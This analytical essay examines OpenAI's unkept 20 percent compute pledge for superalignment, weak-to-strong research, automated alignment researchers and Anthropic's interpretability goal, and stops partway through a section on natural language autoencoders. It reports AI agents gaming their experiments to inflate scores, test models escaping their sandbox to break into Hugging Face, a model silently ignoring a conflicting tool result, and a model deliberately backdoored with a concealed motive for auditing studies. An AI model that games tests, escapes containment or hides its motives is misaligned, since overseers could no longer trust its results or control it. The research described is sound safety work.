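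OpenAI presented this as a reorganisation. Holmes reported in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, a column for *The Information*, that the company said it had folded the researchers into its wider research arm. There is a reasonable case for doing so, since safety researchers who sit beside the people training a model can try their ideas on it early, and the training team is more likely to use methods it helped to develop. Holmes still thought critics had good reason to doubt whether the new structure would give safety enough priority.

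The reorganisation also made the pledge harder to check. The leader of a separate team can compare its compute budget with the promise. Once the researchers are spread across a dozen other groups, no one person sees the total, and each group's manager can assume that the others are providing the promised compute.

OpenAI later closed two other teams with related duties. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised the company on how prepared it and the wider world were for much more capable AI. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group formed in 2024 to explain and promote the company's mission. Neither team did the kind of technical research that Superalignment was set up to do, so their closures are weak evidence about the missing compute. They do suggest that launching a safety team publicly did little to keep OpenAI from closing it.

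By 2026, according to Tech Brew, OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. When *The New Yorker* asked to interview its researchers on existential safety, meaning work to prevent AI from destroying humanity, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," and did not name a team that had inherited the 2023 pledge. Altman said that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". The representative's offhand reply is poor evidence of what OpenAI's researchers work on, and people can continue their work after their team is closed.

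### What OpenAI told the Senate

In July 2024 five senators, including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's safety practices. In the letter, which Schatz's office published, they asked what steps OpenAI would take "to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" and, if it did not plan to do this, what percentage it was dedicating.

The senators had misquoted the pledge in two ways. They referred to OpenAI's computing resources in general, which made the promise much larger than a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. They also referred to AI safety in general, which made the pledge much easier to meet.

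Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied at the end of the month. According to BNN Bloomberg (2024), he said OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise to allocate 20 percent of its compute to safety-related research over multiple years. He also maintained that the company had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across OpenAI, not just one team.

The 2023 announcement supports Kwon on the point about teams, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many of them to contribute. But it does not support him on the purpose of the pledge, which was to align superintelligence. Suppose OpenAI was already using 5 of its 100 units of compute a year to screen out misuse of ChatGPT and test new products. If that work counts, the company could meet the entire 20-unit pledge in four years without doing any research on superintelligence.

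The senators had asked for the actual percentage only if OpenAI did not intend to keep its promise. Kwon avoided the question by saying that it did, and he gave no figure for the compute that the company had already used.

### Publishing a share instead of promising one

Anthropic took a different approach in September 2026 by publishing a measured share of compute for safety work. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company proposed that labs report how much of their research AI systems perform, how well people oversee those systems and how the labs divide their compute, and it gave its own figures as an example. Business Today reports that safety work received around 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development in one week of July, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* dates to July 13–20.

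The news reports conflict over a second figure, 12 percent. Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, describes it as the safety share of research carried out by AI itself, and Mint and Business Today agree. If so, the research that Anthropic handed to AI leaned more towards safety than the rest did. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12 percent as AI-driven research's share of all research compute, in which case the figure doesn't measure safety work. Soni's version has more support, but the three reports are not independent confirmations, since news outlets often repeat one another's reporting.

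The 6 percent is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 20 percent because it is a share of research compute only, which excludes the chips that serve customers. If research used 70 percent of all compute, 6 percent of research compute would be about 4 percent of the total, close to the 5 percent that Gan assumed for a typical lab. "Safety work" is also a broader category than aligning superintelligence.

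In the invented example, OpenAI could have fully kept its pledge in July 2026 while using well under 1 percent of its compute on the promised work. A company that had promised nothing could easily have been using several times that share.

Anthropic's 6 percent figure has weaknesses, since the company chose which week to measure and decided what counted as safety. But Soni reports that it counted compute serving safety and capability equally as capability, so the figure may be an underestimate. Anthropic also cautioned that some safety research depends more on people than on chips. It said it would bring in outside evaluators from several organisations and let them monitor measurements like these, which would be more reliable than its own word.

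Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose the kind of accounting rules that OpenAI's pledge lacked. Each company would log every job its chips perform, including the hours, chip type and purpose, and publish the totals. The rules would give different chips different weights, so a company could not meet a quota by handing over its oldest machines. Dean and Larsen concede that a company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version, but they estimate that stronger auditing would limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's compute, the error would be as large as the share that Anthropic reported for safety.

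Someone must also classify each job by its purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather mistakenly count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else. This makes relabelling less rewarding. Their approach would not have settled the dispute over OpenAI's letter, however, because it separates capability research from everything else, while Kwon's restatement crossed the line between research on superintelligence and the everyday safety of products.

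### What breaking the pledge cost

OpenAI lost staff and some credibility. Kahn counts at least six safety researchers who left in the months around the resignations of Leike and Sutskever. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, told *Vox* that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership". Members of Congress wrote to OpenAI twice that summer. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent the second letter, which The Verge reported in *Democrats push Sam Altman on OpenAI’s safety record* (2024). They cited a "discrepancy" between Altman's public comments and reports of the company's actions. Journalists were still writing about the missing compute two years later.

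It is hard to tell how much of this damage came from the broken pledge. Sutskever left after a failed attempt to remove Altman, Kokotajlo's quoted complaint was about the leadership in general, and Warren and Trahan were asking about whistleblowers and conflicts of interest. The news also broke in the same fortnight as two other embarrassments for Altman, which Fortune (2024) listed beside it: the actor Scarlett Johansson's complaint that a ChatGPT voice sounded like hers, and leaks about OpenAI's treatment of former employees. Some readers probably remembered Johansson's complaint better than the compute pledge.

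The reputational damage from reversal, R in the simple model of lock-in, was real but evidently too small or too late to change what OpenAI's leaders did. According to Tech Brew, the company went on to become a for-profit business, part with the board members who had tried to remove Altman, and keep raising money.

I think OpenAI's failure to keep the pledge had more to do with how late any penalty would come than with how large it would be. Leaders who turned down a request for chips benefited at once, because they could give the chips to another team the same week. They would face a penalty only if someone outside the company found out, and the people best placed to reveal the refusals stood to lose their equity by talking. No single refusal broke the pledge, so OpenAI never had to meet and decide whether 20 percent for safety was worth keeping.

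The pledge also left open who would give up the compute. Gan distinguishes between taking it from customers, which does not delay stronger models, and taking it from capability research, which does. Either choice means a measurable loss for a powerful part of the company, so an executive could support the 20 percent in principle and still object to every practical way of supplying it. Sutskever might have won some of those arguments, but he was no longer there to make them after November 2023.

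The promise's loose wording limited the damage to OpenAI once the story came out. Kwon could tell the senators that the company was keeping its promise, and no outsider could prove otherwise. If OpenAI had published the total from which the 20 percent would be calculated, a schedule, and the name of the team that would receive the compute, everyone on that team would have recognized the first missed quarter and could easily have explained it to a reporter.

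In August 2026, OpenAI did devote a large amount of compute to safety, but for monitoring rather than research. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company began monitoring its riskiest work more closely, which increased that work's compute use by about 20 percent. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. The figure matches the 2023 promise only by coincidence, since it is a percentage of the compute used by the monitored work, not of OpenAI's total compute. If the monitored work used 30 of every 100 units, the monitoring would need 6 more.

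Two events had prompted the change. In July, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. On August 7, OpenAI found that it could not rule out a "critical" level of cyber risk in an unreleased model called Astra. Superalignment had been preparing for AI systems that did not yet exist, so its leaders had no comparable emergency to point to when they asked for chips.

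It is harder to judge whether OpenAI was wrong to drop the programme than whether it broke its word. Kahn's sources did not attribute the refusals of compute to disappointing results, so OpenAI does not appear to have changed course because the evidence pointed to a better agenda. But one source said that the shortage of compute had blocked the team's more ambitious ideas, so nobody knows what those ideas were worth or whether they would have justified the compute.

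OpenAI can still keep the literal promise, since it has until July 2027. In the invented example, all 20 units would take up about 0.7 percent of the company's compute in the final year.

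## The goal of an automated researcher from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI pledged its compute to a particular research plan. Its researchers would build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute to find ways to align stronger systems, rather than work out directly how to align a superintelligent one. OpenAI gave itself four years, until July 2027, to solve the core technical problems. It disbanded the team after about ten months. Researchers at Anthropic have since built AI systems that do some alignment research, and OpenAI has made automating AI research in general one of its main goals.

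### The 2023 research plan

People cannot reliably judge the work of a system far more capable than they are, but they may be able to check one about as good as a human researcher. If that system is trustworthy, its developers can run many copies to work on aligning a somewhat stronger successor, which can then help align the next. A flaw in the first system could carry over to all the later ones, so most of the work OpenAI announced was about making the first one trustworthy.

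The team would start by developing a training method for tasks people find hard to grade. OpenAI planned to have AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems, an approach called scalable oversight. For example, one model could point out suspected bugs in a long program written by another, so a person would only have to check those lines. The team also wanted to study generalization, which here means how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.

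The team would next validate the trained model by automating the search for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal computations. It would then test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether its methods caught them. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that a future model might detect and undermine supervision during training.

OpenAI's four-year deadline was for solving the alignment problem, and the company gave no separate date for building the automated researcher. But the researcher would have to exist well before the July 2027 deadline to do much of the alignment research.

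### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team published its main result, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), five months after the announcement. They asked whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a much stronger model. They had no superhuman models to study, so they used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

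They began by training the small model, the teacher, on questions with correct answers. The teacher then answered a new set of questions, making some mistakes, and the researchers trained the large model, the student, on those flawed answers. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers. The accuracy of this copy is the ceiling, because it shows how well the large model can do with perfect supervision. Their measure of success, the performance gap recovered (PGR), is

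PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Suppose the teacher gets 60 percent of test questions right and the ceiling is 90 percent. A student that scores 75 percent has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, so its PGR is 0.5. A student that copies its teacher has a PGR of 0. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same three training steps and formula.

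When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the student typically recovered about half the gap. This is surprising, since the training rewarded the student for repeating its teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues attribute the result to the large model's earlier training, in which it had already learned a lot about the task, so the teacher only has to show it which task to do. When they also rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with the teacher, it typically recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap, equivalent to a score of about 84 in the example.

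The method did much worse on the task closest to real alignment work, which was predicting which of several answers people will prefer. Companies use reward models that make this prediction to train chatbots. When the student learned the task from a weak teacher's labels, it usually recovered only about 10 percent of the gap, or a score of 63 in the example. Burns and colleagues concluded that current training methods would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work. They presented their own methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend deploying them.

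"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also tested supervision in stages, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. OpenAI's plan depended on a similar process, in which each aligned system was supposed to help align the next. This helped with chess puzzles, but early tests showed only small gains on language tasks and none on reward models.

A more basic limit is that future models may predict human mistakes much better than today's large models predict the mistakes of small ones. Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the teacher's answer to every question, so that the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to almost zero with ordinary training, and from around 0.8 to about 0.05 with the confidence reward. The good results therefore depended partly on the student being bad at imitating the teacher. The large models had also been trained on a great deal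 of human writing about tasks like these, but nobody will have written down the answers to superhuman tasks.

Burns and colleagues listed other assumptions behind the plan, including that models would not already be deceptive before alignment training began, and that moderately superhuman models would exist for long enough to finish the research before much stronger ones arrived. They did not claim that these assumptions were true.

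EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tested several ways to improve weak-to-strong training and found that only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of consistent gains. By the time OpenAI disbanded the team, its best-known line of work had produced a clear measure, an encouraging result and a serious unsolved problem. That is normal for research after a year, and little in it suggested that OpenAI should stop.

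### Automated alignment researchers at Anthropic

Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024, the month he left OpenAI, to lead a team working on much the same problems. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, a main author of the weak-to-strong paper, also went to Anthropic. The company had not promised in 2023 to build an automated alignment researcher, but by 2026 people there were publishing on the subject every few months. In March, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an AI agent that reduces safety failures such as political bias in other models, with little human help.

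A month later, Anthropic gave its AI the problem that OpenAI's team had left behind. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on improving PGR, using two small public models as teacher and student. Two human researchers had first spent seven days refining four of the best published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The nine copies reached 0.97 after another five days. With the invented scores above, the human methods would raise the student from 60 to about 67 percent, and Claude's would raise it to about 89 percent.

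The whole run cost about $18,000. Copies of Claude proposed ideas, wrote code, ran the experiments and shared findings with each other on a forum, but people had chosen a problem with a single number to improve. Anthropic described the problem as unusually well suited to automation and said the result did not make Claude a general-purpose alignment scientist.

Claude's best method also worked on mathematics it had not seen during the research (0.94) and partly on coding (0.47). But the method produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. Anthropic tested only one idea this way, so the failure may be weak evidence about automated research in general, but it suggests that Claude's discoveries were partly tricks that suit a particular pair of small models.

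Some copies also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to each mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to choose that answer. Anthropic caught and disqualified these entries. The 2023 plan was supposed to guard against automated researchers gaming their own experiments like this. The cheating was fairly easy to spot here because people already knew the right answers.

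#### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested the approach on problems closer to everyday safety work. It covered ten kinds of misbehaviour that already have public tests, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed training methods and tried them on a small model. Each attempt had about 30 minutes on one chip, and a run lasted up to 48 hours.

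The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before each experiment. The researchers scored each method by what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result it closed, using a geometric mean over three to five tests. This mean is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by improving on one test and neglecting the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

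On all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They mostly still worked when tested with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. This is better evidence than the April study gave, because the improvements carried over to other tests and models.

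Chen and colleagues also asked 28 safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours. Claude's best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the example of deception, where Claude's best methods closed 85 percent of the gap and the human proposals closed 20 percent on average. Compared with the best human proposal on deception, Claude's best method was only 20 percent better, according to Anthropic.

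The human researchers also had only one try, because Chen and colleagues ran each submitted idea without letting them see the result and revise it. Under the scoring rule, an idea that worked well on three tests and did nothing on a fourth scored zero. Claude could see a zero and try again, and did so about 150 times for each failure. The best of 150 noisy results also looks better than it is. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points too high.

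Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They see the contest as evidence for a division of labour, not as a direct comparison. People would choose the tests, Claude would search for promising methods, and people would refine them. An agent cost about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150, so this arrangement could be worthwhile even if a person with time to experiment would do better. Chen and colleagues also gave 30 runs a human idea to start from, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which Claude chose its own direction.

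The experiment closest to the 2023 plan used a weaker model to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, this process had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. But Sonnet 5 was working to improve scores on the same Petri tests that produced these figures, and the tests covered only the ten chosen failures. Anthropic's full training also has to address other problems, so the two models are not nearly as close in overall alignment as the scores suggest.

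The paper is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* on Anthropic's blog. The title of the other version omits "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. The narrower title fits the evidence better. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, and they did not test whether the improvements last after further training on other tasks.

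#### Research that nobody can easily check

Much of alignment research has no score to improve. A researcher may have to judge whether the results of an experiment on a small model apply to a much larger one, or whether an argument for a model's safety is flawed. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automating this kind of work is dangerous even if the AI system isn't trying to sabotage it. The system could make systematic mistakes that neither people nor other AI systems notice. The research would then seem convincing and make developers unjustifiably confident that their next model was safe.

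Chen and colleagues cite this argument and chose their ten failures partly to avoid the problem, so their success doesn't answer the argument. Automated research now looks useful and cheap for failures that people can measure. There is still little evidence on whether it can do the harder work needed to align a superintelligent system.

### OpenAI's dates for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI returned to the idea in late October 2025, about 17 months after it disbanded the Superalignment team. In a post that Kellogg (2025) reproduces in *Bluesky Thread*, Altman wrote that the company had set "internal goals" of having an automated AI research intern running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026 and "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal", but said it was in the public interest to be open about it.

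Altman set dates for these targets but gave an excuse in advance for missing them. Neither target was specifically about alignment, although OpenAI outlined a new approach to safety at the same time. The Decoder reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, described the intern as a system that would significantly accelerate human research and the 2028 system as able to run research projects independently. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that Altman, when asked when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, answered with the 2028 goal instead of a definition of AGI.

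By March 2026, OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star" for the next few years, Heaven (2026) reported in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*. In June, Altman and Pachocki named it one of three company goals in a new plan. The same day, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock market listing, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 noted in *奥特曼押注2028* (2026).

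OpenAI has kept the March 2028 date but changed how it describes what will exist by then.

| When OpenAI stated the goal | What it aimed for | Due |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | The core problems of aligning superintelligence solved, with the help of an automated alignment researcher | July 2027 |
| October 2025 | An automated AI research intern | September 2026 |
| October 2025 | A "true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
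| June 2026 | AI systems doing a considerable share of research alongside OpenAI's own researchers | March 2028 |
| September 2026 | An automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision | March 2028 |

The June wording sets an easier goal than building a system that runs projects independently. A reader could argue that AI was already doing a considerable share of research in mid-2026. The September wording doesn't rule out independent projects, since a supervised researcher can still run its own, and Fortune (2026) described the 2028 system as one that could set its own research questions. But OpenAI has now stated several versions of the goal and could choose among them when the date arrives.

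### The claim to have built a research intern

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first deadline "according to our measurements". The company defined a research intern as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take an experienced person several days.

This definition dates from at least March, when Heaven described the intern as handling tasks that would take a person a few days. But the September announcement didn't include the number of chips the intern runs on, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI met the part of Altman's goal that called for hundreds of thousands of chips.

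Most of the published figures measure how much OpenAI's researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run programs. By mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this ratio measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Ten agents that spend a day trying the same fix add ten days to the total, even if none succeeds. Judging the claim requires knowing how often the agents complete research tasks and how much help they need.

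OpenAI reported that agents' success rates generally rose between January and July. It used an AI system to classify records of the agents' work and excluded cases where the result was uncertain. It also disclosed that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

OpenAI's definition of an intern allows for human direction, and one intervention could be a short answer to a question. But a task of four to eight hours takes a person at most one working day, while the definition includes tasks of a few days. OpenAI said agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so they probably need more help on tasks that take several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) also noted that agents rarely did high-level planning.

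OpenAI chose the definition, collected the data, classified the results and announced its own success. The claim is plausible, and the company deserves credit for publishing the figure on interventions even though it weakens the case. But a sceptic could accept every number in the announcement and still say that OpenAI had a very good set of coding tools rather than a research intern.

### The dates during the training pauses

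The Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI a good reason to postpone the goal. On July 20 the company temporarily shut down the system that ran much of its training. That summer it paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks. In August it also restricted work on Astra.

OpenAI announced the intern a month later, on schedule, and repeated the March 2028 date. Its own data help explain why the pauses made so little difference to the timetable. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent in the week after the Astra restrictions. Researchers shifted chips to other models, and the number used for those models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

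The pauses are also modest evidence against lock-in, since OpenAI stopped work that might have helped it meet a public deadline less than two months away. The evidence is only modest because the coding agents were already in use and the company could claim the milestone without finishing a new model.

### Why the goal outlived the team

OpenAI's 2023 announcement is a poor explanation for the work that followed. The announcement did not protect the team's compute or the team itself, so it is unlikely to have forced the company to revive the idea over a year later. Anthropic had not made the promise, so ignoring it would not have hurt the company's reputation.

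The announcement may have helped indirectly by bringing together people who believed in the approach. Leike and Kirchner took their knowledge of it to another company, and their belief in it may have made them more willing to continue than a newcomer would have been. But this didn't require a public promise, since a team working on the same idea in private could also have moved and continued the work.

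Commercial value explains OpenAI's persistence better than reputation does. A system that can do machine learning research would help the company build better products faster, and OpenAI expects automated research to lower the cost of advanced AI. The Information called such a system a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI. New labs that had no part in the 2023 announcement also want one, as TechCrunch reported in *An Anthropic researcher just gave us a peek at self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI would have strong reasons to pursue automated research even if dropping the goal did not hurt its reputation.

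Research merit explains Anthropic's work better than lock-in does. The April and August results justify more experiments, and the experiments are cheap. A critic who calls this lock-in would have to show that the same resources would do more good elsewhere, which is hard to show for a project that spent $18,000 on computing. The case for lock-in would be stronger if Anthropic began relying on automated research for questions its staff cannot check, and continued after finding serious errors in it.

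The more plausible criticism of OpenAI is that it abandoned its research agenda too early. It closed a team whose approach another lab then found worth pursuing, and when it returned to automated research, it had broadened the goal from alignment to all AI research. OpenAI still presents alignment as a reason for the work, writing that "An automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher." That is true, but the company no longer promises to use such a researcher mainly for alignment. OpenAI reports the agents' work by stage, such as building code and running experiments, so its figures don't show how much of that work concerns alignment.

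The change matters because automation may speed up both alignment research and the development of stronger models. If both go three times as fast, safety researchers will be no better able to keep up. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where researchers get feedback more easily, so safety researchers could even fall behind.

In 2023 OpenAI planned to build the automated researcher first and then use it to help solve alignment by July 2027. It now expects to have a true automated researcher in March 2028, eight months after that deadline. OpenAI did not mention the 2027 deadline in its September announcement, but wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and cannot assume that alignment research will keep up.

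## Anthropic's goal of detecting most model problems by 2027

OpenAI's 2023 plan included searching a model's internal computations for warning signs. Anthropic later set a public goal for that kind of search. In April 2025, Amodei wrote that the company was "doubling down on interpretability" and had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". He did not say how much staff or compute Anthropic would give this work.

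### The goal and the bet

In the same essay, Amodei gave a slower forecast, writing that he would "bet strongly" on interpretability becoming an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He hoped researchers would use it to check new models for tendencies to lie or seek power and for weaknesses in their safeguards.

The goal's deadline is therefore at least two years before the earliest date in the bet. The goal may be easier to meet than the bet, since a tool that finds most problems could still fall short of a scan that works on very advanced AI. Or Amodei may have set a target that he expected Anthropic to miss unless it sped up. He based the bet on interpretability's "current trajectory", which extra investment could improve. Missing the goal would be weak evidence that the research was failing, because his forecast allowed much more time.

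The date probably reflects when Amodei thought the tools would be needed. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how they worked.

"By 2027" is also ambiguous. Read strictly, it means before 2027 begins, which gave Anthropic 20 months from the essay's publication. Many people would also accept success at any time during 2027, which gave it up to 32 months. Anthropic has never had to choose between these readings.

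Journalists changed the wording when they repeated it. The next day, Gülen (2025), in *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, reported that the goal was for Anthropic "to reliably detect most AI model problems". This leaves out interpretability, so Anthropic could meet Gülen's version with ordinary behavioral tests. The headline's "decode AI" is far more ambitious than detecting most problems.

### Grading the goal with 40 planted flaws

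Suppose Anthropic trains 40 copies of a model, each with one hidden flaw, such as flattering users or leaving security holes in code. Auditors receive the copies without knowing the flaws and may use only interpretability tools.

"Most" means at least 21 of the 40, but a method could easily score 21 by luck. A method that finds half of such flaws on average would score 21 or more in about 44 percent of tests this size. It would score 26 or more in only about 4 percent, so 26 is a safer pass mark.

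"Reliably" is harder to define. Suppose ten teams audit every copy separately. At least one team finds each of 30 flaws, at least five teams find each of 22, and at least nine teams find each of 12. Anthropic could then report that 75, 55 or 30 percent of the 40 flaws were detected. The lowest figure is closest to the ordinary meaning of "reliably", because a company preparing to release a real model may have only one team auditing it.

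The auditors would also need to examine some copies without planted flaws. Otherwise, an auditor could score 40 out of 40 with useless reports that listed flattery, security holes and every other fault for every model.

#### When other tests find the same flaws

Suppose one audit with interpretability tools finds 26 of the flaws and behavioural tests find 24. In behavioural tests, people or other AI systems question the model and watch what it does. The two sets of flaws overlap as follows.

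| | Behavioural tests find the flaw | Behavioural tests miss it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability finds the flaw | 20 | 6 | 26 |
| Interpretability misses it | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Total | 24 | 16 | 40 |

Interpretability found 65 percent of the flaws, so Anthropic could say it had met the goal as written. But a company already running behavioural tests would gain only six detections from it, out of the 16 flaws those tests missed.

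The overlap is still somewhat useful because a second method can confirm a suspicion or explain its cause. But Amodei wanted interpretability mainly because behaviour is a poor guide to deception. He compared questioning a model about its honesty to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. By that reasoning, the 16 hidden flaws matter most, and Anthropic would have missed the goal.

#### Flaws that nobody knows about

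No one has a complete list of a real model's problems, so auditors cannot tell what share they have found. If they find 30 problems in a new model, that could be 75 percent of a total of 40 or 10 percent of a total of 300.

Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applying the same method to the table gives an estimate of 24 × 26 / 20, or about 31 flaws, which is below the true number of 40 because both kinds of test tend to find the easy flaws, while the calculation assumes they find flaws independently. A model skilled at hiding its intentions could make this error much larger.

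Anthropic warned investors in its share-offering prospectus that "emergent capabilities may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed", according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

In a footnote, Amodei also set a condition that would limit how Anthropic could pursue a high score. He compared interpretability to the hidden test set that researchers use to check a trained model. If a company trains a model directly to produce interpretability readings that show no problems, the model may learn to look safe without being safe. Even repeatedly using the readings to adjust training gradually weakens them as an independent check. A score on 40 planted flaws would therefore mean little if Anthropic had tuned its models using the same tools.

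### Sparse autoencoders

A language model converts each word, or part of a word, into a long list of numbers called activations. It then changes that list in a series of stages called layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes one of these lists, x, and tries to rebuild it as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

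Each d is a pattern the SAE has learned, each a is the strength of that pattern in x, and b is a constant. An SAE may have millions of patterns. Training penalises the SAE for rebuilding x badly and for using many patterns at once, so nearly every a is zero for any given word. Researchers then read the passages in which a pattern is strongest and try to name it. Anthropic calls a pattern a feature if it has a recognisable meaning, and it uses AI systems to name features because there are too many for people to go through.

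Anthropic published its first sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper in October 2023, on a one-layer model. It later applied the method to commercial models and found features for ideas as specific as music genres that express discontent. Researchers can check what a feature does by strengthening it. When Anthropic did this with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

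An SAE can help detect a problem only if one of the features it finds corresponds to that problem. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the 30 million features Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized model, covered at most 3 percent of that model's concepts.

### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows the connections between features to try to explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. A list of active features doesn't explain this. Researchers give the model a prompt and record which features are active at each word. They estimate how strongly each feature affects later features and the answer, then draw the strongest effects as an attribution graph. Fortune (2025) likened the tool to the fMRI scans that neuroscientists use to study the brain.

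Anthropic has used these graphs to investigate behaviour that looked dishonest. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use a code tool for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The graph showed that Claude had worked out an answer ending in 91 before calling the tool, and that this early answer affected its reply more than the tool's result did. The researchers found signs that Claude registered the discrepancy but did not think it had planned to deceive the user.

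By April 2025, Anthropic had found by hand only a small number of circuits in models it expected to contain millions. An investigator could use this method to explain a suspicious answer, but it was much less suited to searching a whole model for problems nobody had noticed.

### The 2025 auditing exercise

Amodei's example of a planted fault came from an exercise in which several teams investigated one model. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the model was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic researchers had trained in two stages.

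The researchers first added invented documents to the model's training data. These described a fictional University of Oxford study of reward models, which score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly shared, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

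The teams had to find the motive behind these habits, not just notice a habit such as adding chocolate to recipes. The motive was to do whatever the model believed a reward model would score highly. Amodei did not say how many teams failed.

The exercise showed that people could trace a planted motive in one model. It could not show what share of model problems they would find, because there was only one motive to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that the interpretability tools had worked by helping auditors trace the odd behaviour back to the training data responsible. In later tests, AI auditors succeeded with a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on data that included the invented documents and failed with one trained without them. The successful SAE may have worked partly by helping auditors search for incriminating text, which might not exist for a real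 problem.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a tool that describes activations in ordinary sentences. An NLA consists of two altered copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a list of activations and writes a short description. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list.

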